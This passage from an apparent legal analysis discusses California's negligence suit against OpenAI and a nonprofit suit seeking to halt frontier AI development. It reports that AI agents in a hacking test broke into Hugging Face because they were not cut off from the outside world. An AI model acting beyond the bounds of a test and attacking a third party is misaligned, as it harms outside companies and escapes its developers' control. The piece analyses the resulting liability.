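California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

Foreseeable harm and missing precautions are negligence concepts, whatever statute or doctrine the state finally relies on. OpenAI could argue that nobody could have foreseen the exact course of the attack, a version of the defence that worried Scherer in 2016. It would be harder to argue that any hacking by agents in a hacking test was unforeseeable. The accident also resembles the escaped computer worm for which van der Merwe and colleagues thought a developer might well be liable under existing law.

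The case also looks easier than Weil feared most cases against frontier developers would be. The state can name a precaution, cutting agents off from the outside world during a test, that doesn't depend on making AI reliably safe. Its allegation therefore doesn't rely on strict liability or require a court to decide what the agents intended or whether they are anyone's employees.

The state can also make its allegation without estimating the chance of a larger disaster. Weil designed his punitive damages for this kind of accident, but a judge who accepted the state's account could hold OpenAI responsible for the break-in without considering what a catastrophe would have cost.

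The state has a less obvious problem in showing harm. The direct victim was Hugging Face, a company that can hire its own lawyers, and carelessness that only endangers people does not ordinarily support a negligence claim. A state can sometimes sue to protect the public where a private person could not, and the vetoed SB 1047 would have expressly given the Attorney General that power. Under SB 53, however, the break-in would not count as a reportable loss of control, because nobody was physically hurt. The state's newest law on dangerous AI therefore does not fit the best-known AI accident well, which may be why the state's legal theory sounds so traditional.

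### The suit to stop frontier development

Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes the companies' leaders on the danger to humanity, as Claims Journal reports in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

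The argument about catastrophe is central to this suit. The nonprofits ask for a court order to prevent the harm rather than damages after it, so they avoid the judgment-proof problem. They also avoid the calculation Weil would give to a jury, although a judge would still need some idea of how likely the catastrophe is before stopping an industry.

Calo had thought the executives' warnings carried little risk for their companies. In court, however, the warnings could hurt the companies, because a company can hardly call a danger fanciful after its chief executive has signed a statement about it. If the suit succeeds, lawyers will presumably advise executives to say less, and liability would then create the same problem for public warnings that it creates for internal safety tests.

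The plaintiffs face several obstacles. California's main statute on the subject, the Unfair Competition Law, prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under it only if they lost money or property because of the practice. Staff time that an organisation spends countering the practice may meet that test, as California's Supreme Court held in 2023 in a case doctors brought against the insurer Aetna. But a judge may doubt that a word as broad as "unfair" authorises a court to halt a technology while Congress is debating three bills about it. The companies could also raise a First Amendment defence, at least for their research.

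A court order would bind five companies and leave the rest of the world free to continue. McGinnis made the same objection in 2010 to banning AI research. But a voluntary pause might violate antitrust law, and an order would avoid that problem because the companies would not be agreeing with each other to stop.

Both cases were about three weeks old in early December, too recent for a court to have decided whether either theory is sound.
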